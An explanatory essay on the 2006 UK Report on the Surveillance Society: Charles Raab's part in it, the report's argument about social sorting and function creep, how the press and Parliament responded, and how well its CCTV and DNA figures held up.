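# The 2006 Report on the Surveillance Society and Charles Raab's part in it

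## Who wrote the report and what it argued

*A Report on the Surveillance Society* (2006), by Ball, Lyon and colleagues, examines how governments, companies and other organisations collect and use personal data. Five academics wrote it for the UK Information Commissioner, the independent regulator of data protection and freedom of information. They worked as the Surveillance Studies Network, a group of researchers in the field. One of the five was Charles Raab, a political scientist at the University of Edinburgh who specialised in privacy regulation. The report's main claim is that rich countries already are surveillance societies, because their ordinary administration and business depend on processing personal data.

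### The commission

The phrase "surveillance society" had reached the newspapers in 2004, when Richard Thomas, then the Information Commissioner, told *The Times* of his anxiety "that we don't sleepwalk into a surveillance society". According to *UK*, a news item from Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, three government plans worried him: a national identity card backed by fingerprints, a population register at the Office for National Statistics, and a database of every child from birth to eighteen. Thomas declined to say whether he was for or against identity cards, but he complained that ministers kept changing their account of what the cards were for, from terrorism to immigration to access to public services.

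His office ordered the report in June 2006, as Ball and Murakami Wood (2006) note in *Un rapport sur la société de la surveillance*, the French version of its summary. The finished text is dated September 2006, so the authors had about three months. Thomas launched it on 2 November at the international conference of data protection and privacy commissioners in London. He said there that Britain was "waking up to a surveillance society that is already all around us", a line that Statewatch's *UK* (2006) reproduced the same day. In his press release, quoted in JURIST's *UK information commissioner warns of 'surveillance society' threatening privacy* (2006), he added that unseen or excessive surveillance breeds suspicion and undermines trust.

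Thomas explained his motives the following summer, when Solomon and Stenson (2007) interviewed him for *'Drawing the line' and 'applying the brakes'*. He thought that nobody else would start the debate if his office did not, and that part of a regulator's job was to slow things down so that people stopped to think. He denied that sinister powers were building an Orwellian state. Thomas had already issued the warning when he commissioned the study that bore it out, but its authors did not need his prompting. Norris had co-written *The Maximum Surveillance Society* in 1999, and Lyon had published *Surveillance Society* in 2001.

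### The authors and Raab's part

Kirstie Ball, David Lyon, David Murakami Wood, Clive Norris and Charles Raab share credit for the main text, which Murakami Wood edited, so some catalogues put him first. The University of Edinburgh, for example, lists *A Report on the Surveillance Society* (2006) under Murakami Wood, Ball and colleagues.

The network first commissioned nine expert reports, on borders, citizenship and identity, communications, consumption, crime and justice, urban infrastructure, medicine, public services and the workplace. The five authors condensed these into a long survey of surveillance technologies, how organisations use them, and their social consequences. The report then presents two pieces of fiction, one following a London family through a week in 2006 and the other imagining the same family in 2016, and then a chapter on regulation.

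Raab's earlier work dealt mostly with how governments handle personal data and who restrains them. In 2006 he and Colin Bennett, another political scientist, published *The Governance of Privacy*, a comparison of the laws, codes of practice, technologies and international agreements that protect personal data around the world. In 2005 he wrote a two-part paper with Perri 6 and Christine Bellamy on "joined-up government", the Labour government's policy of getting separate agencies to work together. The policy required agencies to share files, and they examined how this strained data protection. He also led a 2004 study for the Scottish Executive on sharing information about children at risk.

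The volume of appendices to the Surveillance Studies Network's *A Report on the Surveillance Society* (2006) shows that Charles Raab alone wrote the expert report on public services. He argues that British social policy had turned from responding to problems towards preventing them. To prevent a problem, an agency has to identify the people likely to have it or cause it, and for that it needs data from other agencies. Sharing data removes the protection, however fragile, that people had when each service kept its own records under its own rules of confidentiality.

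Raab's most telling example is child protection. After the death of Victoria Climbié, a child whom several agencies had failed to protect, and the murder of two girls at Soham, official inquiries urged the police and social services to collect and share more information, including "soft" material such as allegations. Raab compares these cases with two earlier scandals, in Cleveland and Orkney, where social workers took children from their families on allegations that later proved unsubstantiated. Both kinds of error do damage, but after Climbié and Soham only failing to protect a child was intolerable. Agencies in that position will gather more data and act on weaker evidence. "Joined-up public services mean joined-up surveillance", he concludes. He does not want the sharing to stop, because he thinks better data is essential to the services people have come to expect, but he asks for privacy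 protection that is equally joined up.

The main report is credited jointly, so the credit doesn't show how much of it Raab wrote. Parts of its pages on data sharing, patient confidentiality, the children's database and the public interest began with him, since they repeat his expert report almost word for word. Both versions even contain the same error, giving the savings from a national anti-fraud exercise as "£126" when the context clearly calls for millions. He probably also drafted the chapter on regulation, which takes its list of policy instruments from *The Governance of Privacy*, but no source confirms this.

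### What counts as surveillance

Ball and colleagues start from ordinary record-keeping rather than the spies and detectives that many people associate with surveillance. They define surveillance as "purposeful, routine, systematic and focused attention" to personal details in order to control, manage, influence or protect people, or to decide what they are entitled to. Attention is purposeful when the watcher could justify the reason for it. It is routine when it happens as people go about their daily business, and systematic when it follows a plan rather than chance. It is focused when it gets down to details, usually about people the watcher can identify. A supermarket loyalty card and a hospital's cancer register meet all four criteria, but a neighbour's chance glance over the fence does not.

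This definition doesn't imply that surveillance is bad. Its list of aims includes entitlement and protection, and the Report on the Surveillance Society insists that readers acknowledge the benefits. But the definition is loose in places. The report explains "purposeful" by reference to publicly agreed goals, yet it also counts intelligence agencies' secret interception of telephone calls, to which the public never agreed. It also concedes that some surveillance works on aggregate data. Marketing firms, for instance, attach labels such as "prudent pensioners" to whole streets, and such a label can affect how a company treats a resident without anyone looking up the resident's name.

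Much of the surveillance the report describes involves no cameras. The report uses the computer scientist Roger Clarke's term "dataveillance" for the automated checking of people through records such as transactions, accounts and phone logs. This costs far less than following somebody around, so organisations are tempted to collect more data than their original purpose required.

The report opens with "We live in a surveillance society", a claim the authors apply to "all the rich countries of the world". Press coverage narrowed this to one country. The NZ Herald, for example, reported a warning that Britain was becoming a surveillance society. The narrowing is understandable, because most of the evidence concerns British police computers, British benefits and London transport. The authors also mention American border controls, a Japanese scandal over secret military files and a Canadian government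 database, but these examples illustrate the claim about other rich countries more than they demonstrate it.

### Why surveillance grew

The Report on the Surveillance Society draws its explanation from Max Weber, the German sociologist who studied bureaucracy in the early twentieth century. Its account begins about four hundred years ago, when organisations began to replace personal ties with rules and records. An official who works from a file does not need to know the applicant's family, and is not supposed to take it into account. This partly benefited applicants, whose rights now rested on accurate records as well as on law. But a bureaucracy has to keep those records up to date and supervise the staff who keep them, and both tasks involve watching people. Businesses added bookkeeping and the pursuit of lower costs, and armies and police forces added techniques of identification and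 tracking.

After the Second World War, government departments multiplied until their paper systems struggled to cope. Computers solved that problem, and networks then allowed one department to consult another's records, and eventually one country to consult another's. At every stage the people in charge wanted efficiency, speed, control and coordination. The Report on the Surveillance Society concludes that surveillance "grows as a part of just being modern". Weber feared that the efficient but soulless organisation would become an "iron cage". The report argues that his principles still hold, but adds that surveillance long ago spread beyond the state into companies, communications and entertainment.

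The Report on the Surveillance Society uses this history to reject two popular explanations of surveillance. One is conspiracy. A shop manager who buys credit checks to attract reliable customers is not plotting against anyone, and neither is an official who matches two databases to catch a fraud. The other is technological determinism, the view that machines alone determine how a society uses them. It cites East Germany, which, according to the report, at one time had enlisted up to a sixth of its population as informants with little technology. It also rejects inferring a new system's effects from its capabilities, "especially if those capacities are described by the vendor".

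If surveillance comes with being modern, as the authors argue, it is hard to see what anyone could do about it. They add to the difficulty elsewhere by writing of "lock-in" and of systems that seem to acquire a life of their own. Their best evidence that a society can reverse such a system is the Canadian database, which linked as many as 2,000 pieces of information on each of about 34 million people. When its existence became known, the public protested, the federal Privacy Commissioner took strong action, and the government dismantled it in 2000. On balance, the authors seem to think that intervention works best early, because a system becomes much harder to change once an organisation relies on it.

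### The harms

The Report on the Surveillance Society gives more space to unequal treatment than to any other harm. It describes this as the result of *social sorting*, in which organisations use data to put people into categories and then treat the categories differently. The plainest example is the call centre. A company's computer ranks customers by how much they spend, then puts calls from big spenders in a shorter queue and sends them to more skilled staff. In the fictional part of the report, an insurer runs three queues. Drivers with more than five years of fully comprehensive cover are "Gold" and get the fastest answers from the best agents, sometimes from team leaders. Newer customers with the same cover are "Silver", and anyone with only third-party insurance is "Bronze". Bronze callers hear the same ringing tone as everybody else, so they can't tell that their category is making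 them wait longer. Call centres have begun to sort staff too, by recruiting people whose social background and lifestyle match those of the customers they will serve.

The report is more concerned that the same procedure operates where much more is at stake than ten minutes on hold, as when airlines and border agencies pick out passengers for questioning. It argues that people, once classified, find it difficult to escape the category, and that the sorting makes existing inequalities worse. By its figures, the police DNA database held profiles of nearly 40 per cent of black men in Britain, against 9 per cent of white men. Since the police could take DNA from everyone they arrested, that gap must largely reflect whom they arrested. The effect also outlasted the arrest, because the police kept the profiles even of innocent people and could search them in every later investigation.

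*Function creep* is the spread of data or a technology from its original purpose to others. It usually begins as an administrative convenience. London's Oyster card, a smart card for paying fares, logs journeys so that the system can work out when a passenger has reached the daily maximum fare. The Metropolitan Police asked for journey records seven times in 2004. In 2005 they asked 243 times and obtained records on 229 of those occasions. Each request may have been reasonable, but passengers had handed over their movements in order to travel, and nobody had asked them or Parliament whether the card should also serve as a police record. Identity cards had bothered Thomas for a similar reason, because their purpose seemed to change from one ministerial statement to the next.

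The Report on the Surveillance Society also argues that surveillance corrodes trust. An employer who logs keystrokes shows staff that he does not trust them, and parents who track a teenager by satellite do the same at home. Letting this go on, the report says, "seems like slow social suicide". That is a strong claim for the evidence behind it. The best figures in the report and its appendices come from a 2003 MORI poll that Raab cites, and a single poll cannot show a decline in trust. The results were also mixed. Sixty per cent of respondents were very or fairly concerned about public services sharing personal data, yet fairly high proportions trusted those services with their own information.

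The last harm is distraction. Buying surveillance equipment supports the economy and looks like definite action, so governments may buy it before asking what would work better. The report gives an example from only weeks earlier, in August 2006, when British police announced that they had foiled a plot against transatlantic flights. American officials took this as proof that they needed more passenger data. But the investigators had relied on informers, undercover agents and tip-offs, and the authors could not see what an advanced identity system would have added.

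### Why privacy is too narrow a name

The Report on the Surveillance Society argues that "privacy", the usual word for what surveillance threatens, leaves too much out. It describes privacy law as protecting individuals and relying on them to complain. To do so, a person has to know that something has gone wrong, identify what it was, and find out where to take the complaint. The Bronze caller doesn't know that anything has gone wrong. The company may have collected accurate data lawfully and kept it confidential, and still treat the caller worse than other people.

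Removing names does not solve this, because a company can strip its records of everything that identifies a customer and still use the patterns in them to decide which kinds of people to favour. Much of data protection law no longer applies to such records. The law also expects an organisation to tell people in advance what it will do with their data, but a company that uses data mining, the automated search for unexpected patterns, cannot yet know. The harm falls on a whole category of people, many of whom will never learn that the category exists.

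The authors would therefore rather treat privacy as one part of personal autonomy, and also judge surveillance by its effects on people's opportunities and freedom of movement. They still want to keep privacy law. They write that many of the problems would shrink if large organisations fully obeyed it, and in the chapter on regulation they defend its principles as the only reasonably systematic and practical ethical framework available. The tone here is noticeably more patient than in the opening pages, and is similar to that of Raab's own expert report.

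## How the press, ministers and Parliament responded

### The coverage of November 2006

The media featured the Report on the Surveillance Society heavily on the morning of 2 November 2006, as a blogger on freedom of information law remarked in *Waking up to a surveillance society* (2006). The BBC's website ran the story all day and kept revising it. An early version of BBC News' *Britain is 'surveillance society'* gave the number of closed-circuit television (CCTV) cameras in Britain in its third sentence, up to 4.2 million or about one for every 14 people, and credited the figure to the Surveillance Studies Network. A few days later, BBC News presented the figure as fact, without the credit.

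The press also made other claims sound more certain. Ball and colleagues wrote that CCTV "may capture our image several hundred times a day". In the Independent, Bennetto's *Big Brother Britain 2006* (2006) said that more than 300 cameras could capture readers each day. Reuters, whose story ran in Dawn as *UK becoming 'Big Brother' society* (2006), stated as fact that every person was caught on camera about 300 times daily. Reuters was firmer even about the report's fictional scenes set in 2016, writing that shoppers "will be scanned" on entering a store, where the BBC wrote that they "could be scanned".

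Bennetto gave the fullest of these accounts. He retold the London family's week and explained that people's spending and address can affect how quickly a call centre serves them. But neither he nor the BBC mentioned the benefits of surveillance that the authors had asked readers to acknowledge, or their argument that nobody had plotted the surveillance society. Both also left out the chapter on regulation, so their audiences did not learn what the authors wanted done.

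The BBC's headline is close to the report's first sentence, and its present tense matches the report, which called it "pointless" to discuss the surveillance society as something still to come. But the report used the phrase as "an angle of vision", a way of noticing how much ordinary life in any rich country depends on personal data. In a headline about Britain, it reads as an accusation. Thomas's office had encouraged this reading. Its press release, which *Waking up to a surveillance society* reproduced, defined the term by the routine use of technology to track people's activities and movements. That leaves out entitlement and protection, two of the purposes in the report's own definition. Reporters who had a 140-page document and a morning deadline presumably relied on the press release.

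### Was Britain the most surveilled country?

Some accounts said the report ranked Britain as the most watched country in the West. Statewatch's *UK Information Commissioner*, for example, attributed the words "most surveilled" to the report, but the BBC attributed them to David Murakami Wood, the report's editor. He told the BBC that the UK was "the most surveilled country" compared with other industrialised Western states, because it had more CCTV cameras and looser laws on privacy and data protection. The Daily Mirror told readers that people in the UK were more spied upon than any other population in the free world, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Big Brother Is Watching U.K. in a Big Way* (2006).

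Privacy International, a London campaign group, added to the confusion by publishing a table ranking 37 countries on privacy protection in the same week. *RP ranks low in protecting privacy* (2006), an Associated Press story published by Philstar, reported that Britain came 33rd, just above Russia and Singapore, with Germany and Canada at the top and the United States 30th. The BBC added the table when revising its story, and Reuters reported it in its third paragraph, straight after describing the surveillance report, so a hurried reader could easily take the two documents for one.

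Murakami Wood's remark was therefore an informed opinion, given in an interview. Privacy International's table partly supports what he said about the law, because it ranked countries on how well they protected privacy. It supports what he said about cameras less well, and for that he relied on national counts that nobody had made carefully.

### The Government's case

The first official reply was mild. A spokesman for the Department for Constitutional Affairs told the BBC that the Government had to balance responsible sharing of information against the citizen's rights. The police were more combative. Graham Gerrard of the Association of Chief Police Officers answered Thomas's warning about unseen surveillance by insisting that police surveillance was controlled, since nobody would authorise it unless it was proportionate. This is a fair answer about bugs and undercover officers, but a much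 weaker one about the DNA profiles of innocent people.

Tony Blair, the Prime Minister, took up the subject on 6 November in a Daily Telegraph article and at his monthly press conference, both recorded in 4ni's *Blair* (2006). He told reporters, "The real issue here is not privacy or cost, it is modernity," according to Government Technology's *British Prime Minister Speaks About Biometric ID Cards*. His Telegraph article, reproduced in inza.blog's *We need ID cards to secure our borders and ease modern life* (2007), did not name the report but referred to "last week's arguments about surveillance".

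Blair gave specific reasons for a national identity register. Identity fraud cost £1.7 billion a year, he wrote, and terrorists used up to 50 identities each. Officials testing biometric checks, such as fingerprinting, on visa applicants at nine posts abroad had already caught 1,400 people trying to return illegally. With the register, police could compare 900,000 unidentified crime-scene marks with the fingerprints on file. He also listed safeguards: people could see their own entries, the register would hold no medical or tax records, and organisations would need accreditation and a person's consent to look them up.

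The visa trial is good evidence for fingerprinting visa applicants but much weaker evidence for registering the whole adult population. Blair also listed uses ranging from tackling illegal immigration and terrorism to vetting people who work with children and sparing citizens from having to tell every agency that they had moved house. Two years earlier Thomas had complained that he could not tell what the cards were for, and this article is unlikely to have reassured him. Nick Clegg, then the Liberal Democrats' home affairs spokesman, attacked the scheme on security grounds, arguing in BBC News' *Blair goes on ID card offensive* that large government databases become the favoured target of organised criminals.

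Blair also cited public support, writing that people, when asked, overwhelmingly backed CCTV for catching hooligans and DNA for solving horrific crimes. Jacqui Smith, a later Home Secretary, made the same point to the BBC in June 2008, saying that many people welcomed such devices, according to *ID cards 'could threaten privacy'* (2008). They were probably right about public opinion, but hardly anyone had objected to catching hooligans. The 2006 report criticised uses that nobody had asked the public about, such as police searches of passengers' journeys.

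### Campaigners and sceptics

Campaigners had made similar complaints for years, and could now cite a report the regulator himself had commissioned. The Independent's *Who wants to live in a 'surveillance society'?* (2006), a leading article published on the day of the launch, attacked the DNA database and closed with Thomas's warning. Its best argument concerned consent: Parliament had never debated creating the database and nobody had consulted the public, yet Blair had indicated that he would like everyone's DNA on file. The article also rejected the claim that the innocent have nothing to fear, citing hackers, corrupt officers and the possibility that someone might plant a sample.

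Statewatch made more use of the report's ideas. It applied the report's account of function creep to new cases, including a trial at Heathrow that fingerprinted volunteers to speed them through security. It also updated the Oyster card figures. Police were now making about 170 requests a month for journey records, compared with 43 a year earlier, according to a television programme it cited. Councils had fitted around 500,000 household bins with radio chips to weigh each home's rubbish, mostly without telling the householders.

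Thomas expected a charge of exaggeration, and told BBC radio that the authors were not scaremongering. Brian Sims, who edited the security trade magazine SMT, thought the debate risked losing the benefits of surveillance along with its harms. He did not dispute the report's figures, but he cited the 1,600 people whom the head of MI5 had described as actively plotting or assisting terrorism, and asked, "Can we really ever have too much security in this country?" That number is a strong reason to watch those people but a poor reason to keep everyone's travel records, particularly since the investigators of the airline plot that August had relied on informers and undercover agents.

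In *UK Confidential*, a collection from the London think tank Demos, Edwards and Fieschi (2008) argued that the debate had become polarised. They thought that privacy was changing rather than dying, and that fear of government abuse drew attention away from what companies and individuals did with data. This criticism fits the newspapers better than the 2006 report, which covered shops and call centres at length. Raab, who contributed a joint essay on information sharing and confidentiality to the collection, came to share some of the frustration. In their update in the ICO's *Information Commissioner's report to Parliament on the state of surveillance* (2010), he and his co-authors borrowed the phrase "hyperbolic fog" to describe the exaggerations of both critics and champions.

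### The engineers' alternative

The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Dilemmas of Privacy and Surveillance*, published in March 2007, cited the 2006 report and disputed the idea that more security meant less privacy, which ministers and campaigners both tended to assume. A group of engineers and social scientists under Nigel Gilbert wrote it, and they compared privacy protection to the security features that manufacturers design into cars.

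The group's central idea was the difference between identification and authentication. Identification establishes who someone is, while authentication establishes only that they are entitled to something. A ticket gate, for example, can check that a passenger has paid without identifying them. The group therefore recommended that organisations justify any demand for identity where proof of entitlement would do. It thought engineers could design road charging that kept journeys private, and identity cards that confirmed one fact without recording where the holder had used them.

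If London had built the Oyster card this way, the police would have had far less data to request. That is an advantage over rules that restrict access to data already collected. But an organisation has to want the private design, and many collect names and histories because they find them useful. The engineers recognised this and also asked for stronger powers for the Information Commissioner, prison sentences for serious misuse of data, and research into whether cameras worked.

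They offered less against social sorting, which doesn't require names. The group wanted companies to disclose their use of profiling when asked, but the Bronze caller in the 2006 report has no reason to ask.

### The Commons inquiry

Thomas took the report to the Home Affairs Committee, the MPs who scrutinise the Home Office, in May 2007. Statewatch's *Information Commissioner, Richard Thomas, gives evidence to Home Affairs Committee* lists his evidence with the original report and a follow-up paper. The committee chose Gilbert as a specialist adviser (Dutton, *A Surveillance Society?*, 2008). It is unclear whether Raab gave evidence to this inquiry.

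The MPs published *A Surveillance Society?* on 8 June 2008. They rejected "crude characterisations of our society as a surveillance society", meaning one in which the state networks and centralises all the information about its citizens, but warned that the label could fit unless the Government preserved public trust in its handling of data. The headline of Oates (2008), *UK is not a surveillance society, MPs claim*, emphasised the denial, while Christian Today's, *MPs say UK risks drift to surveillance society*, emphasised the warning.

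The committee had rejected a claim that Ball and colleagues never made, since they too had dismissed the idea of a single plot. The MPs' own account of growing databases and cameras fits the researchers' definition of a surveillance society well enough. *The Government Reply to the Fifth Report from the Home Affairs Committee* (2008), which the Home Secretary presented in July, welcomed the rejection but did not address the warning attached to it.

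The committee's main recommendation was "data minimisation", which its chairman, Keith Vaz, summed up as "least data, for least time". Its members also wanted:

- an annual report on surveillance from the Information Commissioner, with a Government response and a debate in Parliament;
- proof of need before the Government created a major database;
- research into whether CCTV deterred crime before the Home Office paid for any major new scheme;
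- a promise that nobody would attach microphones to street cameras.

The request for research on CCTV came after a minister admitted to the committee that the cameras' effect in preventing crime was hard to quantify. In its evidence, the Foundation for Information Policy Research (FIPR) argued that spending on CCTV had crowded out better ways of reducing crime, an argument similar to the concern about distraction in the 2006 report.

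Ministers accepted the annual report. On much of the rest, they agreed with the principle and said they already followed it. They saw no need for Parliament to debate every new proposal to share data, and they rejected "so-called 'function creep'". They also used data minimisation to argue for sharing, because if one department could reuse details that another already held, the citizen would be spared a second form and the state a second database. Reuse is a sensible way to reduce form-filling, but it gives up the protection that Raab had seen in separate records.

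The engineers' influence is easier to see. The MPs urged ministers to recognise the distinction between identification and authentication, which may well have reached them through Gilbert, their adviser. The Government replied that its identity register would identify people once, when they enrolled, and mostly authenticate them afterwards.

### Raab and the Lords inquiry

The House of Lords Constitution Committee, which examines how laws and policies affect the constitution, appointed Raab Specialist Adviser for its inquiry into surveillance, with Benjamin Goold, a legal scholar at Oxford, as legal adviser. In *Putting Surveillance on the Political Agenda*, Raab and Goold (2009) explain that advisers help to choose witnesses and frame questions, analyse the evidence, and draft the final report with the committee's clerks. This gave Raab considerable access, but the peers had to agree on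 the text and justify each recommendation from the evidence before them. The advisers also kept the committee's deliberations confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which passages Raab influenced.

*Surveillance: Citizens and the State* appeared on 6 February 2009, after about twenty months of evidence. The peers were blunter than the MPs. According to UK Parliament's *Constitution Committee publish surveillance report* (2009), they thought the growth of surveillance and data collection risked undermining the relationship between state and citizen on which democracy rests. They asked for a statutory regime for cameras in the public and private sectors, limits on keeping the DNA of people never convicted, and a legal duty on ministers to consult the Information Commissioner about bills involving surveillance. They also wanted to restrict councils' covert surveillance to offences punishable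 by at least two years in prison. Some councils had used these powers on minor matters, and ministers admitted that some cases had been inappropriate.

*The Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee* (2009) was polite but contained few concessions. Ministers agreed that privacy mattered, but they rejected the proposed duty to consult, called the threshold for councils "arbitrary", and referred the peers to an existing strategy on CCTV. They promised to change the rules on DNA because they had to comply with the European Court of Human Rights' ruling against the United Kingdom in *S and Marper*.

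The peers paid little attention to social sorting, the harm that the 2006 report had discussed at greatest length. Oscar Gandy, an American scholar of surveillance, criticised them for saying so little about discrimination by companies. Raab and Goold conceded the point, explaining that the committee's remit was the constitution and that witnesses had offered only fragmentary evidence on the subject. They also said there was "rather little systematic, empirical evidence" that surveillance discriminates, though they found the argument plausible. Raab was one of the 2006 report's five authors, and the admission suggests that the argument failed to spread partly because its supporters had not yet done the research to back it.

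Another critic, Katja Franko Aas, asked whether Britain was unusual. Raab and Goold replied that answering this would have required comparing many countries in detail, which the peers had no time to do. More than two years after Murakami Wood's interview, Parliament still had no good test of his claim.

### How much the report changed

The best-documented effect of the 2006 report is a second report, which reached Parliament in November 2010. Thomas had submitted the first to the Commons committee, the committee asked for regular reports on surveillance, and ministers agreed. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) then hired the same network to write the factual analysis, as Out-Law News reported, with Raab as first-named author. The second report arrived more than two years after the committee's request. In it, the ICO credited the 2006 report with increasing parliamentary, media and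 public interest. The ICO was not a neutral judge, because it had commissioned the 2006 report, but the news coverage and Thomas's evidence make the claim believable. It is harder to judge how much of the interest came from the research, because Thomas had made "surveillance society" a newspaper phrase two years before the 2006 report was finished.

The next big change in policy had a different cause. In autumn 2007 the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, lost two unencrypted discs in the post containing the child benefit records of about 25 million people. The Government ordered two reviews that November, which recommended that departments encrypt data, train staff and make senior officials answerable for losses. Vaz cited such failures when he launched the Commons report. Ministers could understand this problem without academic research. It was also narrower than the problem of surveillance,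 because encryption protects data from thieves but doesn't limit how the organisation holding the data uses it.

At most, the report strengthened the commitment of the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats to scrap identity cards. Both parties were already promising to do so when Blair gave his press conference, four days after the launch, and they objected to the cost as well as the intrusion. They campaigned against the "database state" in 2010, formed a coalition, and abolished the cards that year.

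The Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 is harder to judge. It limited how long the police could keep the DNA of people never convicted, created a code of practice for surveillance cameras, and made councils get a magistrate's approval for covert surveillance. These measures all resemble what the Lords committee had wanted, and Raab had helped to draft its report. He and Goold thought that such inquiries usually influence policy indirectly and gradually. That may have happened here, but such influence is nearly impossible to prove, and the Strasbourg judgment would have forced a change on DNA anyway. The duty to follow the camera code fell on the police and local authorities, although the peers had wanted binding rules for private operators too. Parliament also left companies free to keep sorting their customers.

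## Whether the figures and the sketches of 2016 held up

### The 4.2 million cameras

Ball and colleagues took their much-quoted figure of 4.2 million CCTV cameras from a 2003 chapter by Michael McCahill, a criminologist at the University of Hull, and Clive Norris, one of their own number. The calculation was slightly older, and McCahill and Norris set it out in *CCTV in London* (2002). They surveyed 211 premises around two busy streets in Putney, in south-west London. Of these, 86 (41 per cent) had cameras, and the 60 that disclosed a number had 4.1 each on average. The rest was multiplication:

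1. London had 251,000 businesses registered for VAT, the sales tax. If 41 per cent of them had cameras, at 4.1 each, that made 421,931 cameras.
2. McCahill and Norris raised the total to 500,000 to allow for streets, transport, hospitals and schools. They called this a "guesstimate" and didn't itemise it.
3. London had 7.2 million residents, so there was about one camera for every fourteen. Applying that ratio to the UK's 60 million people gave 4,285,000.

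The sums are right apart from the rounding. Dividing 7.2 million by 500,000 gives 14.4 people per camera, which makes the national total 4.17 million cameras. Rounding down to 14 raised that total by nearly 120,000, more than the 78,000 or so allowed in the second step for London's streets, transport, hospitals and schools together.

The assumptions matter far more. Channel 4 News' *FactCheck* (2008) pointed out that 49 per cent of premises on Putney High Street had cameras but only 34 per cent on Upper Richmond Road. London's businesses would have had more than half a million cameras if the city resembled the first street, and about 350,000 if it resembled the second. Shops made up 57 per cent of the sample, and restaurants, pubs and cafes another 19 per cent, but only about a quarter of VAT-registered businesses nationally were in such trades. This matters because camera use varied by type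 of business. In McCahill and Norris's own paper, every bank in the sample had cameras but none of the 18 estate agents did, and nearly 37 per cent of London's registered businesses were in business, financial and property services. The last step of the estimate assumed that villages had London's density of cameras.

Some errors lowered the estimate. A chain with hundreds of branches may have a single VAT registration, and the calculation left out private homes. Nobody can tell from the Putney survey whether these omissions cancel out the exaggerations.

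McCahill and Norris had written "at least" 4,285,000. Four years later Ball and colleagues changed this minimum to a maximum, "as many as", and applied it to Britain "now". Politicians used the figure with less caution. Labour ministers cited it twice in the House of Lords, according to a peer whose speech appears in Parallel Parliament's *Protection of Freedoms Bill Debate* (2011). The Conservative David Davis used the one-in-fourteen version when he resigned from the Commons in 2008 in protest at the erosion of civil liberties.

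### Three hundred cameras a day

The report's next claim, that a person "can be captured on over three hundred cameras each day", comes from a story about an invented Londoner, Thomas Reams, in Norris and Gary Armstrong's *The Maximum Surveillance Society* (1999). In one day, Reams visited two schools, a maternity ward, several car parks, Heathrow Airport, a football stadium and a red-light district, among other places. Graeme Gerrard, the deputy chief constable of Cheshire, remarked in IFSEC Insider's *ACPO CCTV lead challenges misconceptions over surveillance* (2011) that only a cab driver who moonlighted as a hospital porter and a train driver could match Reams's day.

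Norris and Armstrong had admitted that the account was "a fictional construction". In 2002 McCahill and Norris still called it fictional, but wrote that it "estimated" what a citizen of London could expect. The 2006 report did not mention that it was fictional and gave only a number and a footnote. David Aaronovitch, a columnist on *The Times*, followed the footnote in 2009 and was amazed to find that Norris had co-written both texts, as an extract in Viva Freemania's *Imaginary numbers* (2009) shows. Norris told the Lords inquiry that he and Armstrong had designed the route to pass known cameras.

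The claim that a person "can" pass 300 cameras in a day is literally defensible, since somebody could have a day like Reams's. But the report places it beside a national estimate, where it looks like a finding. Gerrard counted the cameras that real people passed on their normal journeys around Cheshire and found between 42 and 101, with an average of 68. He counted generously, including shop cameras that might have recorded a passing car. Londoners would probably pass more, but 300 is a poor guess for an ordinary day even in London.

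### The later counts

Gerrard, who also spoke for Britain's police chiefs on CCTV, produced the first serious alternative to the 4.2 million estimate. His force was already mapping cameras so that detectives could find footage. Its community support officers visited premises across Cheshire and recorded 9,766 cameras overlooking publicly accessible space. Urban areas averaged 3.6 cameras per 100 residents and rural areas 0.9. Gerrard chose well-mapped wards in proportion to the UK's urban and rural population, calculated an average of 2.8 per 100, and scaled this up to 1.7 million cameras nationwide. He then added about 33,000 council street cameras, from a trade survey, and an allowance for transport. The exact total in Guinness World Records' *Highest CCTV penetration (country)* is 1,853,681, which implies a transport allowance of 116,000.

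Gerrard's estimate is better than Putney's, because it rests on a whole county and separates town from country. But it still covers only one county, and the method involved some discretion. Weighting his two averages by the national population, which is 64 per cent urban, gives 2.6 cameras per 100 people and would take another 100,000 or so cameras off his total. His lower figure was still enough for Guinness to list Britain as the country with the highest density of cameras, though it warned that figures from other countries were scarce.

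In 2013 the British Security Industry Association (BSIA), a trade body, estimated the number of surveillance cameras in the UK. Its researchers made separate estimates for more than 200 kinds of premises, using the number of properties and their floor area. IFSEC Insider's *UK CCTV* (2013) gives their low estimate as 4.06 million, their middle one as 4.9 million and their high one as 5.9 million. They counted every surveillance camera, including those in storerooms the public never enters, according to Security Today's *Just how many CCTV cameras are there in the UK?* Gerrard had left those out. Both results can therefore be roughly right, and the BSIA's does not show that the Putney survey was correct.

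The BSIA thought its high figure "very unlikely", but it was the one people remembered. A government blog on surveillance cameras gave "up to 6 million" in *Right to privacy* (2016) and "around 6 million" in *Proportionate surveillance* (2017). In 2022 the BSIA counted 21.1 million cameras, which IFSEC Insider's *BSIA's Bigger Picture report underlines growing use of video surveillance* (2022) compared with six million in 2013.

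Other guesses varied even more widely. According to ITPro's *How many CCTV cameras are out there?*, Nick Gargan of the National Policing Improvement Agency put the best estimates at 30,000 to 60,000 cameras, though he was probably thinking of council street cameras. Murakami Wood suggested more than 10 million, including private ones, in a press article that Rampart Productions (2009) reposted.

### Whether the argument needs the number

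The report's central claim was about personal data in general, so it would hold whether Britain had half as many cameras or twice as many. Gerrard accepted that a surveillance society involved far more than CCTV, and listed loyalty cards, communication records and keystroke monitoring. The BSIA conceded less. It found that private cameras outnumbered those of the police and councils by as many as 70 to 1, and Caton (2014), in *Private CCTV systems outnumber government cameras 70 to 1*, quoted one of its officers as saying that this was not the "surveillance society" of the media. That is a good reply to anyone who imagines a single state network, but it does not count against the report by Ball and colleagues, which had included shops and employers from the start.

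A camera count is also a poor measure of how closely anyone is watching. In Putney, staff watched only five systems around the clock, five recorded nothing, and only two could send pictures to an outside body such as the police. Many of these cameras barely meet the report's definition of surveillance.

The number mattered for Murakami Wood's remark that Britain was the most surveilled Western country, and for the authors' credibility. One of them, an expert on CCTV, knew well how rough both figures were.

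### DNA, number plates and crime

The report had stronger evidence for its figure of 3.45 million people on the police DNA database in December 2005, which came from records rather than an extrapolation from a high street. It put this at roughly 5.2 per cent of the population, which is slightly too low, since 3.45 million out of 60 million is about 5.7 per cent. To show the racial imbalance, it said that nearly 40 per cent of black men were on the database, relying on a *Guardian* article whose headline gave 37 per cent. That difference is small compared with the gap between black and white men. After the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, the police deleted more than 1.7 million profiles of people with no conviction.

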